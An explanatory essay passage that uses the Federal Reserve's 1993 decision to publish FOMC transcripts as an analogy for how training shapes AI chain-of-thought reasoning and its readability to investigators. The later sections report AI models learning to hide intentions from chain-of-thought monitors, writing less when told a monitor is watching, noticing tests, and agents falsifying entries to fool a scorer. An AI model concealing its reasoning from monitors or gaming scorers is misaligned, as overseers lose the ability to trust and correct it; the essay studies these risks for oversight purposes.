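The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, offers a rare test of whether people speak differently when they expect their words to be read. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. Staff did record over the tapes, but only after typing a nearly verbatim transcript, which they kept. Most members learned this in October 1993, while a congressman was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and members expected it to do the same with new ones.

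Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The meetings were taped both before and after 1993, so the change shows the effect of expecting readers rather than of being recorded.

Ellen Meade and David Stasavage studied the change in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008). At each meeting Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members gave their views, and those entitled to vote voted. Meade and Stasavage read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member disagreed aloud with his proposal. After 1993 members were less likely to voice disagreement, after allowing for economic conditions and inflation forecasts.

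Meade and Stasavage found no change in how often members cast dissenting votes, which the Federal Reserve had always published. If members had come to agree with Greenspan more, those dissents should have become less frequent too. Members also became less likely to object in discussion and then vote in favour, which suggests publication had made them hold back objections they did not intend to press.

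Hansen and colleagues examined the same years using word counts and the topic program, following the 19 members who were serving when the news came out. A simple before-and-after comparison has two weaknesses. Staff began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed some short remarks, and economic debate may have become more technical everywhere. So Hansen and colleagues also compared newer members with experienced ones. Newer members have more reputation to build, so the prospect of publication should affect them more, whereas a change in editing or in the style of debate should affect everyone similarly.

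The table gives the results for the policy discussion, in which members respond to the chairman's proposal. The last column shows how much more a member's behaviour changed than that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve. Both columns give percentages of the average before November 1993.

| | Average change for all members | Extra change for newer members |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +30% | no clear difference |
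| Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers mentioned | +45% | +78% |

Newer members also kept to fewer topics in this discussion, and their language suggested they were less willing to dissent. But in the earlier discussion of the economy, which members prepare for, newer members cited more data and raised a wider range of topics than before. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the prospect of publication made members both work harder and conform more. Other members, especially Greenspan, also took up newer members' topics more often after 1993. Hansen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the extra work mattered at least as much as the conformity.

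This is a good argument that publication did not harm the committee's decisions overall, and Meade and Stasavage's finding alone does not refute it. But conformity is still a problem for someone who reads the transcripts to find out why the committee acted. Better preparation adds evidence to the record, while conformity removes the objections that would show her which considerations were in dispute. If she compares the transcripts of 1992 and 1996, she may think the members had come to agree when they had only stopped arguing aloud.

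### What training does to written reasoning

A model has no career to protect, but training can also change what it writes. Suppose a developer penalizes the orchestrator whenever its chain of thought mentions the savings target. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer letting the target influence its orders, or by still acting on the target without mentioning it. Both avoid the penalty equally well, so it doesn't favour the honest solution. Davies and Bearman warn that such training can teach models to hide bad intentions without changing what they do.

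Developers can avoid grading the chain of thought, but this may not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant pressure of this kind on Astra, yet Astra's control over its own reasoning grew during training. In one test, OpenAI asks a model to answer a question while following an arbitrary rule in its chain of thought, such as alternating capital and small letters. For chains of thought of about a thousand tokens (short pieces of text), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5.

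A model that can control its reasoning may not use that ability to deceive. OpenAI notes in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that told the model to evade. But in one test, just telling Astra that a monitor would read its chain of thought could make it write disproportionately less. Models also consider unprompted whether someone is testing them. In simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

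The agents that attacked Hugging Face provide mixed evidence. Some falsified entries to fool the scorer they expected, but they discussed this openly in their chains of thought. Newer models may be less open.

The committee members changed their behaviour when they learned that people would read their transcripts, and their earlier transcripts survive for comparison. Training affects every later instance of a model, including those whose transcripts nobody reads. An investigator can compare the model before and after training only if the developer kept or tested the earlier version. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers report tests of faithfulness from before and after the later stages of training, which shape a model's behaviour.

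### A committee, a department and a chain of agents

| | Committee | Department | Chain of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | up to a full transcript of the meeting, but not of private talks beforehand | whatever officials chose to write down | nearly everything, if the office stores it and the developer releases the reasoning |
| Faithfulness | what members were willing to tell colleagues | formal reasons, which may differ from those of the staff | much of the working on long tasks, but often not what tipped a doubtful case |
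| Readability | ordinary language, in one place | ordinary language, spread over many files | easy to search, but often too long for people and sometimes hard to understand |
| Questioning | members can add what nobody recorded, but may be wrong about their reasons | the same, if the inquirer can find the right official | the original instance has ended, and a new one knows only what the office stored |
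| Rerunning | not possible | not possible | possible with the same model, instructions and inputs |

The chain of agents is easiest to read when the task was long, the benefits office kept the full transcripts, and an investigator can rerun the model. Being able to rerun the model matters most for finding reasons, because a rerun can reveal an influence that no agent mentioned. If the office has only summaries and the developer has withdrawn the model, the agents may be harder to read than a committee with ordinary minutes, because investigators can no longer question them.

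A committee is easier to read than an AI organization when a few people decided a disputed question in one recorded discussion, did not expect it to be published, and will still answer questions. A human department is also easier to read when the explanation is an unwritten habit, such as no longer asking for the backs of forms, and someone who remembers how it began still works there.
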